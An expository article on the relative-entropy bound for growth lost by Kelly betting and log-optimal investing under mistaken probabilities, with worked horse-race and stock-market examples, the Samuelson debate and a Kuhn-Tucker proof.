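# Growth lost by planning for the wrong probabilities: the relative-entropy bound

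## Repeated growth, logarithms and wrong beliefs

The relative-entropy bound on growth is a theorem of information theory about repeated investment under mistaken beliefs. It applies wherever resources multiply from one period to the next, as when a gambler stakes the winnings of one race on the next, an investor reinvests all proceeds, or a population of organisms reproduces over generations. In the long run, one way of dividing the resources makes them grow fastest, and finding it requires the probabilities of what will happen. Someone who starts from the wrong probabilities gets the wrong division and, usually, slower growth. Barron and Cover proved in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* (1988) that the growth lost per period is at most the relative entropy of the true distribution with respect to the assumed one. Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, is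 a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

### Why the logarithm

Suppose an investor starts with wealth S_0 and reinvests everything each period. Write R_1 for the factor by which wealth multiplies in the first period, R_2 for the factor in the second, and so on: 1.1 for a gain of ten per cent, 0.5 for a halving, 0 for ruin. After n periods

S_n = S_0 × R_1 × R_2 × … × R_n.

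Plain averages of such factors mislead. A gain of 50 per cent and a loss of 50 per cent average out to nothing, yet together they leave the investor with 75 coins out of every 100. Logarithms cure this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(S_n / S_0) = log R_1 + log R_2 + … + log R_n.

If the periods are independent and share the same probabilities, and the investor divides wealth the same way each time, the terms on the right are independent draws from a single distribution. By the strong law of large numbers, their sum divided by n converges with probability one to the expected value of log R. This limit is the strategy's growth rate. With logarithms to base 2, it is usually called the doubling rate and is measured in bits per period; a rate of 1 corresponds to one doubling each period. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.443 bits.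 If the doubling rate is W, wealth after n periods can still differ from S_0 × 2^(nW) by a sizeable factor, but the logarithm of that factor becomes negligible relative to n as n grows.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, based the case for the logarithm on this step alone. His gambler maximises the expected logarithm of his capital at every bet because "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets", not because of how he values money. The argument fails for another gambler Kelly described, whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. His wealth adds up instead of multiplying, so the law of large numbers applies to the winnings themselves, and he should bet the whole dollar on whichever event has the highest expected return.

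### Two horses

For a gambler who does reinvest, maximizing expected return can be disastrous. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, show this with a race between two horses, a and b, each equally likely to win. The gambler must stake everything but can split it between the horses in any way. A coin staked on a returns three coins if a wins, and a coin staked on b returns half a coin if b wins. The average return per coin is therefore 1.5 coins on a and a quarter of a coin on b, so staking everything on a gives the highest expected return.

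After T races, the expected wealth of a gambler who does this is 1.5^T times the starting sum. But the gambler loses everything the first time b wins, and the chance that b has not yet won is (1/2)^T. After ten races, the expected wealth is about 58 times the starting sum, but the gambler has a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding 59,049 times that sum and a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of holding nothing. If the races go on forever, ruin has probability one. The growth rate reflects this because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

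In this race even the best split loses money. It is half on each horse (the next section explains why the stakes match the probabilities), and wealth then multiplies by 1.5 or by 0.25, which in the long run shrinks it by about 39 per cent a race. A small change makes the example more useful: let the gambler keep some coins in his pocket. Horse b is now pointless, since a pocketed coin remains a whole coin whoever wins. Everything on a still has the highest expected return, and still ends in ruin. But suppose the gambler stakes only a fraction f on a. Wealth multiplies by 1 + 2f if a wins and by 1 − f if it loses, so the growth rate is

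½ log(1 + 2f) + ½ log(1 − f).

The growth rate is largest at f = 1/4, where the two factors are 1.5 and 0.75. It is then 0.085 bits per race, or one doubling about every twelve races. At f = 1/2 the factors are 2 and 1/2, which cancel, so growth stops. Above f = 1/2 the gambler's wealth shrinks towards zero even though every bet is in his favour. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, Breiman credits Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing that favourable games have such a critical fraction.

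The log-optimal strategy for a given distribution, often called the Kelly strategy, is the one with the highest expected log growth factor under that distribution. Vajda and Osterreicher (1993), in *Existence, Uniqueness and Evaluation of Log-Optimal Investment Portfolio*, proved that a market of several stocks has a log-optimal strategy with a finite growth rate exactly when the logarithm of the sum of the stocks' returns has a finite expected absolute value. The two-horse game meets this mild condition.

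### Betting on a false belief

The stake of one quarter is right because a really does win half the time. A gambler who thinks otherwise will choose a different stake. Let P be the true distribution, the one by which outcomes actually occur, and Q the assumed distribution, the one for which the gambler optimised. The growth loss is the difference between two growth rates:

growth loss = (growth rate under P of the strategy optimal for P) − (growth rate under P of the strategy optimal for Q).

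Both terms use P because the gambler's beliefs don't affect the race results. Neither term uses the growth rate he expects, which is computed under Q.

In the two-horse game with a pocket, a gambler who believes that horse a wins with probability q should, given that belief, stake (3q − 1)/2 of his wealth on it, or nothing if that number is negative. If q = 2/3, he stakes half his wealth, which is the critical fraction, and his growth rate is zero. If each horse wins 50 of the next 100 races, he ends with exactly his starting money, while a gambler who knows the true probabilities ends with about 361 times his.

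The growth loss depends on the odds, on what else the gambler can buy, and on how the best strategy responds to a change of belief. Relative entropy depends on none of these. For distributions over a list of outcomes x, with probabilities p(x) under P and q(x) under Q, the definition is

D(P||Q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over the outcomes that P allows. For continuous outcomes an integral over densities replaces the sum. Each term compares how often an outcome happens with how often the believer in Q expects it, and the weights are the true frequencies. One meaning that Barron and Cover mention comes from data compression: if an engineer builds a code for outcomes distributed as Q and the outcomes in fact follow P, the messages come out longer by D(P||Q) bits on average.

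Some terms of the sum can be negative, namely those for outcomes that Q overrates. The total cannot. The proof takes one fact about the natural logarithm, that ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Put z = q(x)/p(x), multiply by p(x), and add up over the outcomes that P allows:

−D(P||Q) = Σ p(x) ln( q(x)/p(x) ) ≤ Σ p(x) ( q(x)/p(x) − 1 ) = Σ q(x) − 1 ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the q(x) on these outcomes add up to at most 1. So D(P||Q) ≥ 0, and it is zero only when Q and P agree everywhere. Changing the logarithm's base only rescales both sides.

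The order of the arguments matters in relative entropy, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If P gives each of two horses one half and Q gives them nine tenths and one tenth, D(P||Q) is 0.737 bits and D(Q||P) is 0.531 bits. The asymmetry is greatest when one of the distributions contains a zero. If Q gives probability zero to something that has positive probability under P, the ratio p/q is infinite and so is D(P||Q). This cannot happen if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, which means that everything with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. Giving a small probability to something that cannot happen does much less harm. A gambler who gives one per cent probability to a third horse that does not exist, and is otherwise right, has a relative entropy of 0.0145 bits.

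### The bound

Barron and Cover's theorem connects the two quantities. Write ΔW(P, Q) for the growth loss. Then

0 ≤ ΔW(P, Q) ≤ D(P||Q).

A strategy optimised for the wrong distribution never grows faster than one optimised for the right distribution, and the shortfall per period is at most the relative entropy of the true distribution from the assumed one. The left-hand inequality holds because no strategy can beat the best one for P when outcomes follow P. The right-hand inequality needs a proof, given below with the stock market, which uses the fact that the inferior strategy is optimal for Q. Over n periods the shortfalls add up in the exponent, so the better-informed investor ends up ahead by a factor of at most about 2^(nD), where D is the relative entropy in bits.

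The table applies this to five gamblers in the two-horse game with a pocket. They face the same odds, and each horse is equally likely to win. The gamblers differ only in the probability they assign to horse a winning. All rates are in bits per race.

| Believed chance that a wins | Share of wealth staked on a | Growth rate | Growth loss | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.208 |
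| 1/2 (true) | 1/4 | 0.085 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 9/10 | 17/20 | −0.652 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| 1 | all | −∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

For the two moderate optimists, the loss equals the relative entropy to the last decimal place. For the pessimist, the loss is less than half the relative entropy. Once he is pessimistic enough not to bet, further pessimism increases the relative entropy but not the loss. The gambler in the last row is certain that horse a will win and stakes everything on it, which is also the bet that maximises expected return. He has given probability zero to an event that happens half the time, so absolute continuity fails and the relative entropy is infinite. The theorem still holds, but it puts no finite limit on his loss.

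The theorem builds on three decades of work. Kelly wanted to give Claude Shannon's rate of transmission, the central quantity of communication theory, a meaning in a setting without encoding. He considered a gambler who hears the results of chance events over a noisy private wire while the betting is still open. At fair odds, the highest growth rate the gambler can reach equals the wire's rate of transmission. In 1961 Breiman proved that Kelly's way of betting is asymptotically the best, by more than one standard. Barron and Cover, who presented part of their work at a symposium in Tashkent in 1984, moved from races to stock markets with returns of any distribution. Their main result was that each bit of side information, knowledge that helps predict the market, at most doubles the investor's wealth. They derived it as a special case of the theorem on wrong distributions. Cover and Thomas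 (1991) covered the growth rate of wealth in a general textbook, *Elements of Information Theory*, whose second edition has one chapter on gambling and another on portfolio theory.

### Is slower growth a loss?

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against the log-optimal strategy for decades. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, says this criticism is part of the reason most finance academics and professionals do not recommend the strategy. Samuelson accepted the mathematics of growth but rejected the idea that growth is what a sensible investor should want.

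Economists commonly describe a person's taste for risk by a utility function, which assigns a worth to each level of wealth; the person prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century, the log-optimal strategy is best by definition. Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, grants that the log-optimal investor is "virtually certain" to end up richer after a long enough sequence, but argues that this does not make the strategy best, or even nearly best, for people with other utility functions. His counterexample is utility proportional to x^γ/γ, where x is wealth and γ is any number except zero. For a person with this utility, the log-optimal strategy falls short however long the horizon.

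In the two-horse game, a person's tastes can lead him to bet more or less than someone with logarithmic utility would, without any miscalculation. With γ = 1, a person values every extra coin equally. He bets everything on horse a each time, knowing that he will almost surely be ruined, because to him the tiny chance of an immense fortune outweighs the ruin. With γ = −1, which makes utility −1/x, a person dreads low wealth more than he would with logarithmic utility. He stakes about 12 per cent instead of 25, however many races remain, and accepts a growth rate of 0.063 bits instead of 0.085.

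Kelly conceded that if play stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on what being broke or being rich is worth to the gambler. He claimed that in an endless game, the log-optimal gambler eventually gets ahead of one who bets any other fixed fraction, and stays ahead. Breiman extended the comparison to rivals who change their stakes as they go. He showed that for any rival strategy, the ratio of the rival's fortune to the log-optimal gambler's converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most one. If the rival's shortfalls in expected log growth add up without limit, this ratio converges to zero. The log-optimal strategy also has the shortest expected time to reach a very large target fortune.

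Breiman assumed that the periods are independent and alike. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, allowed returns to follow any random process. Their investor maximises the expected logarithm of wealth at each stage, given everything known so far. They proved that no rival who also lacks foreknowledge can infinitely often exceed this investor's wealth by a factor that grows exponentially. They named Samuelson as an author who regards the logarithm as one utility function among many, and hoped to convince readers "of its more fundamental character".

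The theorems only partly answer Samuelson, because he had already granted what they prove. *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011), written in 1979, concedes that the log maximiser will end up ahead of him with probability approaching one, but he still acts on his own tastes for risk. The theorems do show that the growth rate is not an arbitrary measure for anyone who wants to know who will be ahead in the end, because it determines the answer. They do not establish how long this takes. Ziemba, a defender of the strategy, reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each returning on average 1.14 for every 1 staked. In 1,000 runs that began with 1,000 units, log-optimal stakes led to a median of 17,269 and took 166 runs past 100,000, but left 130 runs no better off than at the start, and one run with only 18 units. With half-sized stakes, the worst result was 145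 and a single run passed 100,000. Ziemba concludes that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct and are reasons for caution in using the strategy.

The dispute matters much less for populations, because a lineage of bacteria, for example, has no preferences. Rivoire and Leibler point out that if populations with different strategies start out together, the one with the highest growth rate almost surely comes to dominate, so growth rate is a natural measure of fitness that requires no utility function. This holds in the long term, but another strategy may well be ahead over a few generations.

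The dispute doesn't affect the truth of the bound, which compares expected logarithms and holds whether or not anybody cares about them. It does affect whether the bound limits the harm that a mistaken belief does to the person who holds it. For an investor who wants growth, or a lineage that persists by growing, D(P||Q) is an upper limit on that harm. For the cautious gambler who stakes 12 per cent, it limits only the growth that somebody else would lose. His own loss from a false belief, measured by his own utility, has to be calculated separately, and relative entropy sets no general limit on it.

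## A horse race where every coin is staked

Relative entropy gives the growth loss exactly in the simplest kind of betting, a race in which the gambler must divide all his wealth among the horses and only the coins on the winner pay. Cover and Thomas begin their chapter on gambling with it. Horse x wins with probability p(x), and when it does, each coin on it comes back as o(x) coins. The numbers o(x) are the odds. The gambler puts a share b(x) of his wealth on horse x, and the shares add up to 1. If x wins, his wealth multiplies by b(x)o(x), so his growth rate is

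W = Σ p(x) log( b(x) o(x) ).

### Stakes that ignore the odds

Calculus suggests the best shares. Shifting a coin from one horse to another stops being worthwhile when p(x)/b(x) is the same for every horse, and since both sets of numbers add up to 1, that means b(x) = p(x). To prove that this is a maximum, Cover and Thomas multiply and divide by p(x) inside the logarithm, which splits the growth rate into three parts:

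W = Σ p(x) log o(x) − H(P) − D(P||b).

Here H(P) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) is the entropy of the race, which measures how unpredictable the winner is. The gambler's stakes b affect only the relative entropy, which is smallest when b equals P. The best strategy is therefore proportional betting, in which the fraction of money staked on each horse equals its probability of winning.

The odds don't affect these stakes. As Kelly wrote, "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!" Suppose the bookmaker doubles the odds on one horse. Whenever that horse wins, every gambler who backed it ends up with twice as much as he would have before, whether he staked one per cent of his wealth on it or ninety. The change adds the same p(x) bits to each gambler's growth rate, so none of them has a reason to change his stakes. This is why half on each horse could be the best split in the two-horse race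 without a pocket, even though one horse paid three coins and the other half a coin.

Once the gambler may hold back some of his money, the odds usually matter. They don't if the reciprocals 1/o(x) add up to exactly 1, which is what "fair odds" means from here on. A gambler who puts a share 1/o(x) of his stake on each horse then gets back exactly what he staked, whichever horse wins. Kelly called these cancelling bets, and they have the same effect as holding money back. If the reciprocals add up to less than 1, the same bets guarantee a profit, though proportional betting still gives the fastest growth. If they add up to more than 1, the track is taking a cut, and a gambler who can hold back some money usually should.

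Proportional betting is also less risky than it sounds because opposing bets cancel. At even money, a gambler with 100 coins who thinks horse *a* has a 60 per cent chance of winning puts 60 coins on *a* and 40 on its rival. Forty coins on each side cancel, which leaves him in the same position as if he had bet 20 coins on *a* and kept 80. Meister (2024), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, derives the rule in this form for contracts that cost *r* and pay 1 if an event happens. An investor who believes the event's probability *q* is greater than *r* should spend a fraction (*q* − *r*)/(1 − *r*) of his wealth on them.

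### A loss equal to the relative entropy

A gambler who believes Q will stake q(x) on each horse, at any odds. Compare him with a gambler who knows P. If horse x wins, their wealth multiplies by q(x)o(x) and p(x)o(x) respectively. The odds cancel in the ratio of the two, which is p(x)/q(x). Taking the logarithm and averaging over the true frequencies gives

growth loss = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ) = D(P||Q).

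The growth lost in this race therefore equals the upper bound in Barron and Cover's theorem, for every pair of distributions and every set of odds.

Two horses race at even money, so a coin on the winner returns two, and horse a wins with probability 0.6. A gambler who knows this stakes 60 per cent of his wealth on a and 40 per cent on the other horse. His wealth is multiplied by 1.2 if a wins and 0.8 if it loses, so his growth rate is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or 0.029 bits per race. Someone who believes the chance is 0.8 multiplies his wealth by 1.6 or 0.4. His growth rate is −0.122 bits per race, which is below the best rate by 0.151 bits, the value of D(P||Q). Someone who believes the chance is 0.5 stakes equally on both horses and gets his own money back after every race, so his growth rate is zero, 0.029 bits below the best.

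Suppose each gambler starts with 1,000 coins and horse a wins 60 of the next 100 races. The gambler who knows the true chance ends with about 7,490 coins. The one who believes 0.5 still has 1,000. The one who believes 0.8 has about a fifth of one coin, even though he correctly picked the better horse. Luck matters a good deal over so few races. The gambler who knows the true chance ends with 986 coins if horse a wins 55 races, and about 56,900 if it wins 65. But even with 65 wins, the gambler who believes 0.8 ends with only 219.

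Cover and Thomas describe another game, in which a dealer turns over a shuffled deck of 26 red and 26 black cards, one at a time, and takes bets at even money on the colour of each. A gambler who keeps count, and splits all his money between red and black in proportion to the cards of each colour left, finishes with 9.08 times his starting sum whatever order the cards come in. A gambler who treats every card as a fresh coin toss stakes half on each colour and finishes with what he started with. Relative entropy exactly accounts for the difference. The second gambler considers all 2^52 sequences of two colours equally likely, but only those with 26 of each colour can occur, which is about one sequence in 9.08. For the whole deck, D(P||Q) is therefore the logarithm of 9.08, or 3.18 bits.

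The equality still holds with some trading costs. *Growth Optimal Investment in Horse Race Markets with Costs* (Iyengar and Cover, 2000) studies an investor whose winnings stay in the winning asset until he sells some to back the others, and who pays a proportional fee on each sale and purchase. The fees lower the growth rate by an amount that doesn't depend on how he divides his money, so they cancel just as the odds do. With three equally likely assets that each pay six for one, a 20 per cent fee cuts the best growth rate from 1 bit to 0.61. Planning for the wrong distribution lowers the growth rate by a further D(P||Q).

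### Closer to the truth than the bookmaker

When the odds are fair, their reciprocals are positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Call it R, with r(x) = 1/o(x). Cover and Thomas read it as the bookmaker's estimate of each horse's chances. A gambler who stakes according to Q multiplies his wealth by q(x)/r(x) when x wins, and his growth rate becomes

W = Σ p(x) log( q(x) / r(x) ) = D(P||R) − D(P||Q).

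The gambler's wealth grows only if his distribution is closer to the truth, in relative entropy, than the bookmaker's. In the even-money example, the bookmaker implies a probability of one half for each horse, which is 0.029 bits from the truth. The gambler's estimate of 0.8 is 0.151 bits away, so his wealth declines at a rate equal to the difference, 0.122 bits per race. If he agrees with the bookmaker, his wealth stays the same, however wrong they both are. *Adaptive strategy in Kelly's horse races model* (2022) calls this the null strategy.

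For a gambler who knows P, the second term is zero and the growth rate is D(P||R), the bookmaker's error. It is zero when the odds match the true chances, and as Kelly noted, any departure from those odds helps the gambler. With two horses at even money, the growth rate is 1 − H(P), which is 0.029 bits when the favourite wins six races in ten, 0.531 bits when it wins nine in ten, and one bit when it always wins.

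*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on prediction tournaments, connects gambling with the grading of forecasts through this decomposition. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. At fair odds, the gambler's growth rate is his average log score minus the bookmaker's.

### Overconfidence and ruin

In the even-money example, believing 0.8 and believing 0.4 are errors of the same size in opposite directions, but the first reduces growth by 0.151 bits per race and the second by 0.117. A gambler who believes 0.8 puts 20 per cent of his wealth on the rival horse, which is half its true probability of winning. One who believes 0.4 puts 40 per cent on horse a, which is two thirds of its true probability and so a proportionally smaller shortfall.

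Because of the logarithm, the damage comes from staking too little on a horse. Each time a gambler halves his stake on horse x, the term for that horse falls by p(x) bits, and there is no limit to how many times he can halve it. Staking too much on a horse wastes at most the coins placed there. This difference makes relative entropy asymmetric. A gambler who gives 60 per cent to a horse that is certain to win loses only 0.737 bits per race, while one who is certain of a horse that wins 60 per cent of the time has an infinite loss.

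An infinite loss can take a while to appear. Suppose an outsider wins one race in a hundred, and a gambler stakes only a millionth of the proper amount on it, dividing the rest among the other horses in the right proportions. This lowers his growth rate by 0.185 bits per race compared with a well-informed gambler's. If he stakes nothing on the outsider, his wealth grows faster than the well-informed gambler's, by 0.0145 bits per race, until the outsider wins and he loses everything. He has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 races, so his record may look excellent for some time. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) requires the gambler to bet something on every horse so that he never goes completely broke.

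### Why small errors cost little

Most errors are less dramatic. Write the belief as q(x) = p(x) + ε(x), where the errors ε(x) add up to zero because both distributions add up to 1. For small z, ln(1 + z) is approximately z − z²/2. Putting this into the definition of relative entropy gives

D(P||Q) = −Σ p(x) ln( 1 + ε(x)/p(x) ) ≈ −Σ ε(x) + ½ Σ ε(x)²/p(x).

The first sum is zero, so only the squares remain. With two horses, an error ε in the probability of one of them reduces growth by about ε²/(2p(1 − p)) nats per race. Making the error ten times smaller therefore makes the loss about a hundred times smaller. The table compares the approximation with the exact loss, both in bits per race, when horse a's true chance of winning is 0.6.

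| Size of error | Exact loss, chance underrated | Exact loss, chance overrated | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.117 | 0.151 | 0.120 |
| 0.3 | 0.277 | 0.449 | 0.271 |
| 0.4 | 0.551 | ∞ | 0.481 |

The same rule holds for mistakes in the stake. In a double-or-nothing game, an error ε in the fraction of wealth staked costs about ε²/(8p(1 − p)) nats. (Meister derives this quadratic form too, but prints the coefficient as 1/4, which is twice too large.)

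Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, call this pattern the error-squared principle and find it in several other games. In one, two friends disagree about the probability of an event and bet at the midpoint of their estimates, each staking more when they disagree more. If both estimates are right on average, a friend's expected gain is proportional to the variance of the other's error minus the variance of his own. For Kelly betting near even odds, they approximate the growth rate as 2(δ² − ξ²) nats, where δ is the bookmaker's error and ξ is the gambler's. In the even-money race, a gambler who puts the probability at 0.65 has half the bookmaker's error. The formula then gives a growth rate of 0.0216 bits, and the exact value is 0.0213.

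Aldous and Bruss leave out events with probabilities near 0 or 1, and the p in the denominator shows why. An error of one percentage point reduces growth by 0.0003 bits when the true chance is 0.6. If a horse wins two races in a hundred and the gambler believes it wins one, the same error reduces growth by 0.0056 bits, nearly twenty times as much.

### Every set of stakes implies a belief

Any shares b(x) that add up to 1 form a probability distribution, and they are the best stakes for someone who believes that distribution. So a gambler who divides his money by habit, superstition or fear loses exactly as much growth as someone who believes b, which is D(P||b). Cover and Thomas use this to compress text. They treat a gambler's bets on successive symbols as estimates of the symbols' probabilities, and the more money he would make on a text, the more they can shorten it.

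Many gamblers work out the Kelly stakes and then bet only half as much, a practice known as half Kelly. At fair odds, holding back the other half is equivalent to staking it in the proportions R, so half Kelly is full Kelly for the belief halfway between the gambler's and the bookmaker's. At even money, the gambler who believes 0.8 therefore bets as if he believed 0.65. His growth rate rises from −0.122 bits to 0.021, and after 100 races with 60 wins he has about 4,370 coins instead of a fifth of a coin. Other fractions correspond to other weighted averages of the two beliefs.

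According to *KellyBench* (2026), Bill Benter bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model and adjusted for its errors. He combined the model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, then staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount. At fair odds, these precautions would have the same kind of effect, since each moves the belief implied by his stakes towards the market's.

### Profit with a worse model

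In *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, Hubáček and Šír (2020) argue that a bettor can profit without a more accurate model than the market's. They accept the bookmaker decomposition, which can suggest otherwise, for a gambler who bets by Kelly's rule, but point out that he could bet in other ways. In one of their examples, the true chance of winning is 0.6, the odds are even, and the bettor believes the chance is 0.9. If he bets one coin each time, he expects a return of 80 per cent and earns 20 per cent on average. He still profits because he uses the model only to choose which side to bet on, and that side is the right one. With the same belief, full Kelly stakes would shrink his wealth by 0.42 bits per race.

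Hubáček and Šír argue that getting the direction right is easier and favours the bettor, because the bookmaker must name a price before the bettor chooses a side. If the true chance, the bookmaker's price and the bettor's estimate are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, they can fall in six equally likely orders. The bettor picks the profitable side in four of them, although his estimates are no better than the bookmaker's. He loses this advantage if he makes the same mistakes as the bookmaker, because then he never sees a bet worth making. Hubáček and Šír therefore recommend training models to disagree with the market. They prove that if both sides' estimates are right on average, flat bets profit most when the two sets of errors are perfectly negatively correlated, because the true chance then always lies between the two estimates and every bet is on the right side.

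The decomposition still holds when a bettor profits with a model no better than the bookmaker's, as one example shows. Both outcomes of a match have a true chance of one half. The bookmaker gives the home team 0.3 and the bettor gives it 0.7, so they are equally far from the truth, and full Kelly betting yields no growth. Half Kelly yields 0.126 bits per match, the whole of D(P||R), because it amounts to acting on the average of 0.3 and 0.7, so the bettor's stakes match the true probabilities.

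Something similar holds for any profitable bet at fair odds. Suppose a bettor holds back most of his wealth and commits a small fraction λ to bets that return, on average, more than they cost. For small enough λ, his growth rate is close to λ times the average profit per coin, so it is positive. By the decomposition, the distribution implied by his stakes and the wealth he holds back must then be closer to the truth than R. A bettor can therefore profit with a model that is worse than the market's, but only if the model and the market price together are better than the price alone. In the extreme case of perfectly opposed errors, a bettor who knew the relative size of the two errors could work out the true chance from his own estimate and the price. Hubáček and Šír are right that the model need not be more accurate, but they also suggest that the bettor needs no information advantage, which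 is true only of the model taken alone.

Their simulations show how much a bettor's disagreement with the bookmaker is worth. They drew the true chances and both sides' estimates from a joint distribution, with 30 bets in each of 10,000 rounds and no margin for the bookmaker. In one set of runs, the bettor's estimates correlated at 0.85 with the truth and the bookmaker's at 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95, so the bettor was never better informed. He picked about 70 per cent of winners throughout. Flat bets earned him 3.14 per cent when his estimates correlated at 0.85 with the bookmaker's, and lost him 5.46 per cent when that correlation was 0.95.

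Real bookmakers were harder to beat. Hubáček and Šír trained a neural network on player statistics from American professional basketball and tested it on 9,093 games from 2006 to 2014, against bookmakers whose margins ran from about 2.5 to 4.5 per cent. The bookmakers' favourites won about 69 per cent of the games. The network picked 67.6 per cent of winners when it was trained with no penalty for agreeing with the odds, and 67.2 per cent with a moderate penalty. The moderate penalty nevertheless raised profit from 0.38 to 1.74 per cent when stakes were spread over several games to get the most expected profit for a given variability. Flat bets, the kind their theory is about, lost money at every setting, though a well-chosen penalty cut the loss from 5.12 to 0.39 per cent.

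## A stock market and the Kuhn-Tucker proof

In a horse race, each ticket pays off in only one outcome, so the odds cancel and the growth loss can be derived in one line. Shares are harder to analyze because most of them keep some value whatever happens, several can rise together, and there is usually no formula for the best portfolio. Barron and Cover's theorem still applies. Their proof uses the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which every log-optimal portfolio satisfies, so it doesn't need to calculate the best portfolio.

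### The market

Barron and Cover describe a market of m assets by a list of m numbers, X = (X_1, …, X_m). Each X_i is the price of asset i at the end of the period divided by its price at the start, so it is 1.03 if the price rises three per cent and 0 if the asset becomes worthless. The investor doesn't know X in advance. The true distribution P and the assumed distribution Q are now distributions over whole lists, so each describes how the assets move together as well as individually.

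A portfolio b = (b_1, …, b_m) gives the share of wealth in each asset. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, which rules out borrowing and bets on a fall in price. One coin invested this way becomes

S = b·X = b_1 X_1 + b_2 X_2 + … + b_m X_m

coins by the end of the period. This is the wealth factor, and the growth rate is its expected logarithm, W(b, P) = E_P log(b·X), where E_P stands for the average under P. Cover and Thomas contrast this with the standard theory of investment, which looks only at the mean and variance of returns. The growth rate depends on the whole distribution of X, so a mistake about any part of it may matter.

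The horse race is a special case in which X_i equals the odds o_i if horse i wins and 0 if it loses. Cash is an asset whose price ratio is always 1, so holding it is equivalent to leaving money unbet.

Thomas Cover's lecture *The natural mathematics arising in information theory and investment* describes a market with two assets, cash and a "hot stock" that either doubles or halves each period. An investor who puts a share b of his wealth in the stock multiplies his wealth by 1 + b when the stock doubles and by 1 − b/2 when it halves. If the two outcomes are equally likely, neither asset grows in the long run, since cash keeps its value and the stock's doublings and halvings cancel. But an investor who keeps half his wealth in each multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.75 each period, which gives a growth rate of ½ log(9/8), or 0.085 bits, about six per cent a period. The growth comes from trading every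 period to keep the proportions at one half, selling some stock after each rise and buying some after each fall.

The growth rate is the same as in the two-horse game with a pocket. A coin in this stock is equivalent to half a coin in the pocket and half a coin on horse a, which pays three for one, because both are worth two coins if a wins and half a coin if it loses. Putting half the wealth in the stock is therefore equivalent to betting a quarter of the wealth on the horse.

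### Moving a little wealth

Suppose b* is log-optimal for P, with wealth factor S*, and let b be any other portfolio, with wealth factor S. An investor who holds b* moves a small fraction λ of his wealth into b. His new wealth factor is

(1 − λ)S* + λS = S* × ( 1 + λ(S/S* − 1) ).

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the move changes his growth rate by

E_P ln( 1 + λ(S/S* − 1) ).

This cannot be positive, because b* was already the best. For small λ, ln(1 + λz) is close to λz. Dividing by λ and letting λ shrink to zero therefore gives E_P(S/S*) − 1 ≤ 0, or

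E_P( S/S* ) ≤ 1.

On average, then, a rival ends the period with at most one coin for each coin that the log-optimal investor has.

The last step needs care because S/S* can occasionally be very large, which makes the approximation poor. Cover and Thomas appeal to a theorem about limits of averages. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* caps the large values first and then raises the cap. A third way uses the fact that, for any fixed z, ln(1 + λz)/λ increases to z as λ shrinks to 0. Since S/S* − 1 is never below −1, the averages increase to the average of the limit.

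The inequality is also sufficient. If every rival's expected ratio against b* is at most 1, then b* is log-optimal. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. For a positive random quantity Z, Jensen's inequality follows from the fact that ln z ≤ z − 1. Put z = Z/E(Z) and take averages. The right-hand side becomes zero, which leaves E ln Z ≤ ln E(Z). Applied to the wealth ratio, this gives

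E_P log( S/S* ) ≤ log E_P( S/S* ) ≤ log 1 = 0,

so no rival grows faster.

A rival could put everything into a single asset i, in which case S = X_i. The expected value of X_i/S* is therefore at most 1 for every asset. For the assets in the optimal portfolio it is exactly 1. To see this, average these expected values using the weights b*_i. The result is E_P(S*/S*), which is 1, and an average of numbers no larger than 1 can reach 1 only if every number with a positive weight does. So b* is log-optimal exactly when

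E_P( X_i/S* ) = 1 for every asset with b*_i > 0,

E_P( X_i/S* ) ≤ 1 for every asset with b*_i = 0.

These are the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, named after a general method for finding a maximum under inequality constraints. Here the constraints are that no share may be negative. An investor can use the conditions to confirm that a portfolio b* is the best with one check per asset, instead of comparing it with infinitely many other portfolios. They don't provide a way to find b*.

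In the two-horse game with a pocket, the gambler who stakes a quarter of his wealth on horse a multiplies his wealth by 1.5 or 0.75. The check for horse a is ½ × 3/1.5 = 1, and for the pocket it is ½ × 1/1.5 + ½ × 1/0.75 = 1. For horse b, which returns half a coin when it wins, the check is ½ × 0.5/0.75 = 1/3. This is less than 1, so the gambler is right not to bet on horse b. When he has to stake every coin, the check for horse x is p(x)o(x)/(b(x)o(x)), or p(x)/b(x). It equals 1 when b(x) = p(x), which is proportional betting.

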